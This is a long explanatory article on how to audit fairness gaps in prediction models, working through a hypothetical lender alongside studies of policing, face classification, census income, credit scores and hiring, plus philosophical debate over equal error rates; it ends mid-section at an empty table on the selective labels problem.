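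Such failures may be uncommon in practice. Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, criminal defendants, pedestrians stopped by police and law school applicants, and found that all four nearly met the condition. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of bars. When their test gave a result, its direction was almost always correct, whereas the standard outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the decision-makers had favored. But the new test misses moderate differences in the bar when base rates are far apart, as they were among the law school applicants.

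They also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The signs are reversed because a search is a burden. If officers search a group more often and find contraband less often, they are probably searching its members on weaker evidence. The results indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. The standard outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this implausible because it conflicts with a large body of earlier research. They couldn't check their own condition on these data because agencies recorded many details only when officers carried out a search.

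A more ambitious approach is to estimate the bars directly. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a "threshold test" that estimates each group's risk distribution and bar at the same time. They applied it to vehicle searches in a dataset of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. Gaebler and Goel object that the estimates depend on the mathematical form the analyst assumes, and the data alone can't settle which form is right.

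### Recall and the false-positive rate as a pair

Raising a group's approval threshold lowers its recall and false-positive rate or leaves them unchanged, because the lender approves fewer good payers and fewer defaulters. A riskier pool of applicants often lowers both rates too. Group B is lower than group A on both, so we can't tell from these two rates whether the explanation is a higher threshold or a riskier pool. The COMPAS gaps are ambiguous in the same way, since both rates were higher for Black defendants.

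When a group has lower recall and a *higher* false-positive rate, the scores must be worse at separating good payers from defaulters in that group, at least over part of their range. A difference in the bar alone can't produce this pattern. Suppose a model approved 92% of good payers and 50% of defaulters in group A, but 72% of good payers and 60% of defaulters in group B. Lowering B's bar would keep its false-positive rate at 60% or above, and raising it would keep recall at 72% or below, so no change to the bar could match A's figures.

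### Accuracy

Accuracy averages the model's success with two kinds of people, using the base rate p as the weight:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Suppose a model has 90% recall and a 50% false-positive rate in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds, yet its accuracy is 78.8% in group A, where 72% of people would repay, and 71.6% in group B, where 54% would. Accuracy differs because the model is better at recognizing good payers than defaulters, and group A has a larger share of good payers. If the model instead approved 80% of good payers and refused 80% of defaulters, its accuracy would be 80% whatever the base rate.

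Two groups can have the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. For example, the lender might make 60 mistaken approvals and 140 mistaken refusals in another group of 1,000, the reverse of its errors in group A. Accuracy would be 80% in both groups, but the lender would refuse loans to more than twice as many good payers in the second group.

A model can also improve accuracy less in the group where its accuracy is higher. Approving everyone would be right 72% of the time in group A and 54% of the time in group B. The lender's scores raise accuracy by 8 points in A, to 80%, and by 20 points in B, to 74%.

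The maximum accuracy a model can reach also depends on how predictable people are. Of the applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying, 30% will default, so no rule based on the same information can be right about more than 70% of them. The lender already achieves the maximum accuracy for its applicants, which is 80% in group A and 74% in group B. Closing this gap by improving the model for B would require new information.

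### Gender Shades: an accuracy gap on an easy task

An accuracy gap is much stronger evidence of a poorer model when the task involves little inherent uncertainty. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classified photographed faces as male or female. It used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. Across the three systems, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

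Loan repayment depends on events that have not yet happened, but a human viewer can usually tell whether a portrait shows a man or a woman. These were official portraits with steady lighting and little variation in pose. Three annotators assigned the labels using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The systems received only the faces, so some uncertainty remained, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 30 points. Buolamwini and Gebru mention that the photographs themselves may have contributed, because manufacturers calibrate default camera settings for lighter skin.

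They also showed why developers might have overlooked the problem. In two existing face benchmarks, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. A system could fail on many of these women and still have a high overall score.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for a 2019 paper. All three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The second audit used the same faces, so most of the earlier errors had been avoidable. But the companies knew about the benchmark by then and may have improved more on its portraits than on photographs in general.

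### Bias, variance and noise

In most tasks, a gap can come from both the model and the limits of what anyone could predict. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these sources. They imagine training the same type of model many times on different random samples of past cases. They then compare its predictions for each person with the best prediction that anyone could make from the available features. Each group's error rate has three components:

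- Noise comes from the errors that even the best prediction would make.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, arises where the model's most common prediction differs from the best one.
- Variance arises where the prediction changes from one training sample to another.

The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. The lender's accuracy gap comes entirely from the difference in noise, because its decisions are already as accurate as its information allows.

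If an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying, the best prediction is repayment, which is wrong 30% of the time. If 8 of 10 models, each trained on a different sample, predict repayment and the other 2 predict default, the average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. In Chen and colleagues' formula, variance accounts for 20 percentage points of this error and noise for 18. Noise adds less than 30 points because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. If only 2 of the 10 models predicted repayment, the most common prediction would be default, and variance would reduce the error from 70% to 62%.

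The split is useful because each component has a different remedy. A difference in bias suggests that the type of model suits one group better than another, as when a straight line fits one group's data but the other group's data follow a curve. The remedy is a more flexible model. A difference in variance often means that the developer has too few records from one group and should collect more. The remedy for a difference in noise is better features, such as the rent payment records that raise accuracy in group B from 74% to 78% in the lending example.

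If the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected error rates only if it gets new information or performs worse than it could for at least one group. Chen and colleagues therefore object to forcing error rates to be equal before trying to collect better data, especially in medicine, where a deliberately worse prediction could harm a patient.

A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but separating bias from noise requires assumptions about the data. To avoid these assumptions, the developer can compare two models that use the same features. The noise is the same for both, so any difference between their gaps must come from bias or variance. The developer can also plot each group's error rate against the number of training records and extend the curve. Any gap that would remain with unlimited data can't come from variance.

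Chen and colleagues tried these methods on 32,561 census records, training a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model, which did not use sex as a feature, missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%, so variance caused part of it. Chen and colleagues estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

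Overall error, by contrast, was higher for men. By one estimate, even the best prediction would be wrong for between 10% and 19% of men but only 4% to 7% of women. A smaller share of the women in the data were high earners, so a guess of "under $50,000" was right more often for women, although it was wrong for every woman who earned more. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model served women better.

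The gap in missed high earners was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. In other occupations the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing "managerial" into narrower categories might help. This is still a hypothesis, but a developer could act on it by collecting more detailed job categories.

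In a second study, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Neither group size nor the base rate explained the differences in error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates despite similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%). Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which again shows where better features might matter most. In a third study, on predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the projections suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap.

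### Four ways in which groups can differ

Chen and colleagues' method helps a developer decide what to change. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how the groups differ and which gaps those differences would produce even with the best possible model. It describes four basic differences, called shifts. In the first two, the features help cause the outcome, as income affects repayment, while in the other two the outcome causes the features, as an illness causes symptoms.

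- Covariate shift: the groups have different features, but the same features imply the same chance of the outcome. One town's loan applicants may have lower incomes than another's, although people with equal incomes repay equally often in both.
- Outcome shift: the groups have the same features, but these imply different chances. Two towns may have the same incomes, but the main employer in one is about to close, so applicants there are more likely to default than their incomes suggest.
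- Label shift: the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Flu may be more common in a school than in an office, while causing the same fever and cough.
- Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different. A rash may be as common on dark skin as on pale skin, but its redness is harder to see.

Real groups often differ in more than one of these ways. In each of these cases, even the best possible prediction may perform unequally across groups, so a gap alone can't show that a better model was available.

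To find out what accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group in some respect, then compare the classifier's performance on the reweighted population and on that group. Each person's weight is the probability that someone like them belongs to the group. In the lending example, the auditor matches the population to group B by score.

| Score | All applicants | Share from group B (the weight) | Weighted number | Accuracy at this score |
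|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 2/7 | 200 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 1/2 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 700 | 5/7 | 500 | 70% |

Accuracy for all 2,000 applicants is 77% before reweighting and 74% afterwards, the same as group B's own accuracy. The difference in scores therefore accounts for the entire gap. The result changes if group B has the same risk distribution as group A but faces a bar of 0.8. Reweighting then has no effect because the scores already match, and recall is 77.1% for the population but 62.5% for group B. This 14.6-point gap must have another source, which in this case is the stricter bar.

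An auditor can match people across groups on their features, true label or score. Which of these matches removes the gap depends on the type of shift and on whether the model uses group membership as a feature. Pfohl and colleagues derive the following results for the best possible model of each type.

| Type of shift | Model does not use group membership | Model uses group membership |
|---|---|---|
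| Covariate | Features or score | Features or score |
| Label | True label | Score |
| Outcome, presentation or a mixture | None of the three | Score |

Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome and receive the same score, so matching on features removes the gap between groups. Under label shift, a model can have 90% recall and a 50% false-positive rate in both groups and still show an accuracy gap of 7.2 points. That gap comes from the difference in base rates alone and disappears when the auditor matches on the true label. If the model also uses group membership, it gives lower scores to the group with the lower base rate. Recall then differs between the groups, and matching on the true label no longer removes the gap.

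Under outcome or presentation shift, the same features imply different chances of a positive label in the two groups. A model that isn't given a person's group must therefore give the wrong score to members of at least one group. With access to group membership, the best model gives correct scores for both, and any remaining gap comes from how the scores are distributed in each group.

Matching on features is unreliable when the features reveal group membership almost perfectly. A model can then infer the group without being told, and hardly any people from different groups have similar enough features to compare. Matching will therefore appear to explain the gap whatever the true type of shift.

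### What the simulations and census data showed

Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory by generating 70,000 artificial records for each type of shift, training models on 50,000 and testing them on the rest. The results generally agreed with the predictions. Matching on features removed the gap in average prediction error only under covariate shift or when features revealed the group. Giving the model access to group membership improved its predictions in most of the other settings. It did not improve recall and the false-positive rate together, since one often got worse when the other improved.

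They then used census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and, in a separate task, whether a person with a low income had public health insurance. Base rates differed widely between racial and ethnic groups in both tasks. For example, 50.4% of white people and 20.0% of Hispanic people in the income data earned more than $50,000. In the insurance data, 50.7% of Black people and 29.9% of white people had public coverage.

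Despite this similarity, the gaps in the two tasks seemed to have different causes. In the income task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly, and matching on features explained more of the gaps, which is roughly what covariate shift would produce. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and matching on features generally didn't explain the gaps. People with the same recorded features must have had different chances of being insured depending on their group, perhaps because the survey features left something out. A developer should therefore look for missing features or consider group-specific predictions in the insurance task before the income task.

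Calibration showed a similar pattern. When the model did not use race or ethnicity, the same score corresponded to different outcome rates for nearly all groups in the insurance task, but mainly for the small "Other" group in the income task. The errors were minor in both tasks. For the "Other" group, training a separate model fixed the problem, but adding group membership to the shared model did not. Pfohl and colleagues think the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had relatively few records.

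### When matching excuses a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that matching on features can make a badly fitted model look acceptable. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay, whether their credit history is long or short. The lender's model approves every good payer with a long history, but it was trained on few short histories and refuses everyone who has one. If 10% of group A and 40% of group B have short histories, recall is 90% in A and 60% in B. An auditor who reweights the population so that 40% of it has short histories will find a recall of 60%, the same as in group B. The 30-point gap then appears to reflect only the groups' different credit histories, but the model is wrongly refusing 320 good payers for every 1,000 applicants in group B.

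The calculation shows that the lender treats people with the same credit history alike, but not whether it treats people with short histories sensibly. To find that out, the auditor has to either check how often such people repay, or train a better model and see whether the gap shrinks.

Matching can also conceal deliberate discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, where an analysis that compares only people from the same neighborhood will find no racial difference. Gaebler and Goel describe an equivalent case in policing, where officers search people on weaker evidence in minority neighborhoods but treat everyone within a neighborhood alike. An auditor should therefore ask whether the decision-maker had a good reason to use a feature before matching on it.

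### Calibration by group and outcomes near the threshold

To check calibration by group, an auditor sorts each group's members into narrow bands of scores and compares each band's repayment rate with its score. Comparing the groups only with each other would miss the error in the example of short credit histories. The model there is equally wrong about both groups, so their repayment rates agree at every score, but neither matches the score.

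Miscalibration matters most near the bar, where it can make the same bar stricter for one group, as in the diabetes example. Gaebler and Goel consider this a double standard even when unintentional.

DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) provide statistical tests for both calibration by group and outcomes at the bar in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*. They use "predictive parity" to mean equal outcomes at every score, not equal precision. To estimate the repayment rate at the bar, they average the outcomes of approved borrowers, giving more weight to those with scores closest to it. If the estimates differ between groups, the lender can raise the bar for one group or lower it for the other, so that both meet the same real standard at different scores. Lowering a bar is harder to get right because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused.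 DiCiccio and colleagues suggest lowering it temporarily to collect some.

Both checks need people with comparable scores. DiCiccio and colleagues imagine a lending model that gives every man a score below one half and every woman a score above it. No man and woman share a score, so comparing the groups at the same score can't reveal a difference, however unfair the model is. The check at the bar has a similar weakness. If nobody in a group had a repayment probability between 0.6 and 0.9, its lowest-scoring approved members would repay 90% of the time even with a bar of 0.6.

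Repeated records from the same people can also mislead an auditor. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each, then added 10,000 records from 10 people to one group. The added records reversed which group the miscalibration seemed to favor. Their test avoids this problem by giving each person equal weight.

Neither check can detect redlining with calibrated scores, so the auditor also has to ask what information the lender could have used.

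### From a pattern to the next check

The table lists common patterns, with repayment as the positive outcome. It assumes that the groups are large enough to rule out chance and that the recorded outcomes are correct.

| Pattern | Candidate causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A group has higher precision and a lower selection rate | A stricter bar, or risk that is easier to judge in this group | Compare repayment just above the bar and the spread of scores |
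| A group has higher precision and a higher selection rate | A safer pool of applicants, which may hide an unequal bar | Compare repayment just above the bar |
| Precision is equal, but one group has lower recall | More good payers with low scores, or a stricter bar | Match on score, then compare repayment just above the bar |
| A group has lower recall and a higher false-positive rate | Scores that separate good payers from defaulters less well | Retrain with more data, another type of model or new features |
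| Accuracy differs, but recall and the false-positive rate are equal | Different base rates | Match on the true label |
| Accuracy differs on a task that people find easy | A poorer model for one group, or poorer inputs such as badly exposed photographs | Check the group's share of the training data and the quality of its inputs |
| The gap shrinks as the training set grows | Variance | Collect more records from the worse-served group |
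| The gap remains with more data and more flexible models | Noise, from features that predict less well in one group | Find where the gap is widest and collect new features there |
| People with the same score repay at different rates in each group | Miscalibration, which can turn one nominal bar into two real ones | Recalibrate by group and measure the gaps again |
| The gap disappears after matching on features | A different mix of people, a model that fits some of them badly, or a feature used to exclude a group | Check calibration among people with those features, and ask why the lender uses them |

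## Why do gaps in the false-negative rate matter in lending and hiring?

A false negative harms the rejected applicant more than it harms the institution. The lender loses the profit on one loan and can usually lend the money to somebody else, while the applicant may go without a car or a home, or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

Lenders and employers rarely find out that they wrongly rejected someone. A lender sees the loss when a borrower defaults and can tighten its rules, but it doesn't see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A lender that learns only from its losses will therefore correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. Similarly, an employer doesn't see how well a rejected candidate performs at another firm.

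The harm is greater when many institutions rely on the same score. Suppose three lenders each refuse 27.8% of group B's good payers. If their errors were independent, all three would refuse only about 2% of these people. If they use the same score and threshold, all three refuse the same 27.8%. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) notes that landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores too, so a misleading score can also keep a person from getting housing, insurance or a job.

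### The argument for equal opportunity

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity, which requires equal false-negative rates, when false negatives are the greater fairness concern. Hardt and colleagues support equal opportunity because requiring equal recall shifts the "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, which can collect better data. Without that requirement, a lender that only maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to learn how to recognize good payers in a small group. Those good payers are then harmed by the lender's errors and can do nothing about them.

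"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimates what equalizing false-negative rates would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. It counts people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Its hypothetical lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. The paper finds the most profitable thresholds for Asian, white, Hispanic and Black applicants under several rules.

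| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one threshold for everyone, Black good payers were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian good payers. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for good payers of every race.

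The ranking of these costs is more informative than their size. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because this showed the differences between the rules more clearly. A borrower with a score of 620 has an 18% chance of such a default, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues also warn that a recall gap does not prove unfairness. They compare two imaginary scenarios. In one, the score depends partly on a feature that merely reveals a person's group, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it depends on wealth, which directly affects repayment. They prove that scores, groups and outcomes can follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both scenarios, so an auditor who has only that data can't tell them apart.

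### Uncertain prediction and group averages

A group with a lower base rate tends to have a higher false-negative rate even if the lender never sees who belongs to it. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains this with a model in which uncertainty pulls people's scores toward their group's average:

expected score = γ × true ability to repay + (1 − γ) × group average

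Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Suppose γ is 0.5 and average ability is 0 in the first group and −1 in the second. An applicant with an ability of 1 then has an expected score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. So if two applicants are equally able to repay, the one in the second group is more likely to fall below the threshold.

Deleting the group variable doesn't help, because the group average still affects scores through features such as income, debts and assets. A good payer with weak records gets the score that fits people with weak records on average, and the group with the lower base rate usually has more people with weak records. Telling the imaginary lender who belongs to group B would change nothing, since its scores are already right for both groups. Deleting other informative features can widen the gap. If that lowered γ to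 0.2, the expected scores of the two equally able applicants would be 0.2 and −0.6, a difference of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Reich found the same pattern in a United States Census survey. A model used people's assets, debts and monthly income to predict whether they could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. About 93% of people who had studied beyond high school could, compared with 89% of the rest. The model didn't use education, yet the less educated group had lower recall and a lower false-positive rate at every threshold.

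Reich also proved what it takes for the group with the lower base rate to have recall at least as high as the other group's. The proof starts from the fact that recall equals precision times the selection rate, divided by the base rate. Unless prediction is perfect or the classifier treats everyone in a group alike, at least one of two conditions must hold:

- The group makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of good payers.
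- Its predictions are more informative, meaning that its precision is at least as high as the other group's and a larger share of the people refused would have defaulted.

The imaginary lender meets neither condition. Group B makes up 43% of the good payers but only 38% of the approved applicants. Its precision is lower than group A's, and in both groups 70% of refused applicants would have defaulted. Group B's recall therefore had to be lower. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting one does not guarantee equal recall.

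### Less informative credit files

In Reich's example, the scores are equally informative about both groups, but real credit data are often less informative about disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson studied credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, inferring race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious delinquency among mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson used delinquency on other debts. This is a rough substitute, because among people who did get mortgages, only 35% of those seriously behind on the mortgage were also seriously behind on other debts.

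The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for everyone else. Fitting a separate model to each group barely helped. With one type of machine-learning model, the AUC gap between minority and other applicants was 0.047 when the groups shared a model and 0.048 when each had its own. Giving the groups equal weight in training reduced the gap only to 0.046.

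Differences in credit files explained more of the gap. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files with past defaults or few types of loan were also less informative. Blattner and Nelson attribute about half of the AUC gap to these differences (46% for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones). Most of the rest arose among people with no past default. Their incomes may be more exposed to sudden shocks, which would make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap.

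To estimate how noise in credit scores affects lending, Blattner and Nelson modeled lenders who combine the score with other information. The noise had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would raise the approval rate for minority applicants from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing almost half of the gap with other applicants, whose rate was 54.5%. Nearly half of that increase would come from fewer mistaken rejections. Blattner and Nelson call a rejection mistaken if the applicant's true risk was low enough for a loan. Their error rate therefore differs from the false-negative rate, which depends on whether the applicant would in fact repay.

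Better information doesn't always lead to many more approvals. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, from 35.7% to 36.5%. Mistaken approvals would become rarer, but mistaken rejections would become more common. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the method for identifying borrowers close to the approval threshold worked less well for them.

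There was little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. Borrowers near the approval threshold defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate difference. Much of the disparity in approvals could therefore come from the information in applicants' credit files. The disparity may also perpetuate itself, since people who can't get a loan can't build the record that would make their next score more reliable.

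### Approving more people or learning more about them

Reich distinguishes two ways to raise recall for a group with a lower base rate. Affirmative action lowers the group's threshold, and "affirmative information" collects more data about its members. The two can give quite different results, as the running example shows.

With the original scores, the lender would have to approve 350 more people in group B to close the recall gap, and 245 of them would default. Suppose new data split the 500 people who score 0.3 into 150 with a 0.8 chance of repaying and 350 with about a 0.086 chance. The lender could then approve the 150 without changing its threshold, adding 120 good payers and only 30 defaulters.

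A lender could also meet an equal-recall rule in a third way, by refusing 200 of the 300 people who score 0.7, which lowers group A's recall to 72.2%. The table compares all three responses. Its unit of profit is what one repaid loan earns, and each default loses 1.5 units.

| | No change | Approve 350 more in B | Refuse 200 more in A | New data on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, A | 91.7% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 91.7% |
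| Recall, B | 72.2% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 94.4% |
| Precision, B | 78.0% | 58.2% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Defaulters approved, B | 110 | 355 | 110 | 140 |
| Profit | 675 | 412.5 | 625 | 750, minus the cost of the data |

Without new data, a profit-seeking lender would comply by refusing more people in group A, because this would cost it 50 units of profit instead of 262.5. The lender would then turn away 140 more good payers without helping anyone in group B. A regulator who wants group B to gain would have to require a minimum recall as well as equal recall.

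The example still supports the claim that an equal-recall rule encourages lenders to collect better data. The new data would increase profit by 75 units without the rule and by about 120 with it, because they would also spare the lender most of the cost of complying. Whether the lender buys the data depends on the price and on whether any available data can separate good payers from defaulters that well.

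Reich used the survey data to compare the two remedies, affirmative action and extra information about less educated people. The extra information covered household finances, family structure, food security and use of social programs. When Reich let a profit-maximizing lender choose new thresholds, affirmative action raised the less educated group's recall modestly and lowered the other group's. Extra information left the more educated group's recall almost unchanged. It also raised the less educated group's recall by more than affirmative action did, except when mistaken approvals cost the lender very little.

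The exception arises because better data can reveal bad risks as well as good ones. If the imaginary lender's threshold were 0.25, it would approve everyone in group B, and its recall for the group would be 100%. With the new data, it would refuse the 350 people whose chance of repaying is about 0.086. Thirty of them would have repaid, so recall would fall to 94.4%. Extra data can also be intrusive. An applicant might reasonably object to telling a lender whether their family has enough to eat, even if the answer improves the prediction.

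The new data in the running example raise group B's recall above group A's, but B's precision remains lower. B meets Reich's first condition because it now makes up 45% of approved applicants and 43% of good payers.

### Loans that harm the borrower

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off, and the false-negative rate does not count this harm. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models it by supposing that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

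By this measure, the 350 extra borrowers with a 0.3 chance of repaying would lose an average of 82.5 points each. The average change across all of group B, including people without loans, would go from a gain of 12.75 points under the original policy to a loss of about 16. The 150 people identified using the new data would gain an average of 30 points each. A loan can hurt the borrower even if the lender breaks even. For example, the 200 people with a 0.6 chance of repaying, based on their rent records, would lose an average of 15 points each.

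Liu and colleagues applied their model to the Black and white groups in the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of Black people. Equal opportunity didn't, and its effect on them was close to that of maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the policies lowered the average.

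They also prove that equal opportunity can do harm under other conditions, particularly when the disadvantaged group is small. In the running example, refusing people in group A is cheaper for the lender than approving bad risks in group B. The reverse would be true if B had fewer than about 190 applicants with the same mix of scores. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group that has a lower selection rate but higher recall, as group B does once the lender has the new data.

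Liu and colleagues' lending model leaves out much of the harm from false negatives, because a refusal has no effect on a person's score. They say that this harm appears as a growing disparity between groups, and that a lender could add the direct harm of refusal to the model. They also show that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the people it wrongly refuses are then better risks than it thinks.

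Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank able to predict the effects of its loans should choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a set limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method for lenders who can't predict these effects. The method estimates the effects from records of what happened to people after an earlier classifier's decisions, using a measure such as their savings rate. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), Kasy argues more broadly for studying how automated decisions affect people's welfare. He argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups.

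### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that they matter because fairness is usually about how we treat people, not what we believe about them. A score that is equally accurate for two groups gives a lender grounds for a belief about an applicant, but the lender still has to decide how many mistaken approvals to risk to avoid a mistaken refusal.

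Hellman therefore compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives, not by the false-negative rate alone. For the imaginary lender, the ratio is 2.3 in group A (140 to 60) and 0.7 in group B (110 to 150). Good payers in group B could reasonably ask why the lender's mistakes usually favor applicants in group A but go against applicants in group B.

The lender can answer that it weighs the errors identically for everyone and that only the risk distributions differ. This would refute a claim that unequal ratios are always unfair, but Hellman claims only that they are a good reason to suspect unfairness. An auditor with that suspicion could ask why the lender never collected the data that would have identified 120 more good payers in group B.

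Hellman adds that more accurate algorithms would lessen the unfairness. The new data do reduce group B's mistaken refusals from 150 to 30, but group B's ratio becomes 4.7, twice group A's. An auditor who looked only at the ratio might miss how much the new data helped group B's good payers.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. In his example, the people in two rooms each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the chance on each coin and predicts heads if it is above one half. It uses exactly the relevant information and ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. Yet its false-negative rates can differ between the rooms if they contain different mixes of coins. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria,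 only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness.

Robert Long, another philosopher, similarly concludes that false-positive rates are morally irrelevant in themselves. One reason to agree is that a group's error rate may not be the risk that any one member faces. No good payer in group B has a 27.8% chance of refusal, because the lender decides each case on the person's score alone.

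The coin example is persuasive partly because the chance printed on a coin is fixed, whereas a borrower's score depends on what the lender chose to find out. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that lenders know less about some groups than others, and a predictor can use its information perfectly even if the lender neglects to collect more. Hedden could reply that any unfairness then lies in the data collection or in society, not in the predictor. That distinction is fair, but an auditor usually has to judge the lender's whole process.

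Hedden's example is strong evidence that fairness does not require equal error rates. It does not refute Hellman, because a gap can be a reason to investigate even if some gaps turn out not to reflect unfairness.

### How the stakes change with the decision

How much a false-negative gap matters also depends on the loss from a mistaken approval. If approving an unsuitable person loses L and approving a suitable one gains G, approving someone breaks even when their probability of being suitable is L / (L + G), which is 0.6 for the imaginary lender.

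At the first screen of job applicants, a false positive may waste only an interview. Suppose the employer loses one unit by interviewing an unsuitable candidate and gains nine by interviewing a suitable one. It should then interview anyone with at least a 10% chance of being suitable. At the final decision, the employer might lose three times as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one, and the threshold would be 75%. An employer who used the 75% threshold at the first screen would reject many people worth interviewing.

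Interviewers can correct a screen's false positives but not its false negatives, because they never meet the people it rejected. Suppose a screen advances 90% of suitable men and 70% of suitable women, and interviewers then hire 80% of the suitable candidates they meet from each group. The employer hires 72% of suitable men and 56% of suitable women, but an audit of the interviews alone would show no gap.

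At the final stage of hiring, false negatives can be unavoidable because there are fewer jobs than suitable applicants. If ten suitable people compete for one position, the employer must reject nine of them, however good its judgement. A high false-negative rate at this stage is therefore not evidence of poor prediction, but a persistent difference between groups over many such decisions would still need explaining.

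Both kinds of lending error can do more harm when the loan is larger. A lender that mistakenly approves a small unsecured loan risks a small sum, and the borrower risks a damaged credit record and collection costs. A mistaken refusal may stop someone from repairing the car they need for work, and it denies a person with a thin credit file the chance to build a record. Lenders can therefore often afford to approve more small loans to reduce false negatives.

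A good payer who is refused a mortgage may have to wait years to own a home, which is one of the main ways families build wealth. But a borrower who defaults may lose both the home and the deposit. The lender can recover part of its money by selling the property, and Blattner and Nelson assume it loses 40% of the loan. Lowering the threshold for mortgages can therefore do more damage to the borrowers it is meant to help, which strengthens the case for getting better information before approving more people.

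## What can an audit say when true outcomes or group labels are missing or wrong?

The imaginary lender refused 60 good payers in group A and 150 in group B, but a real lender's records would contain neither number, because a lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects employers, who see only how the people they hire perform.

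A real auditor would have only these counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
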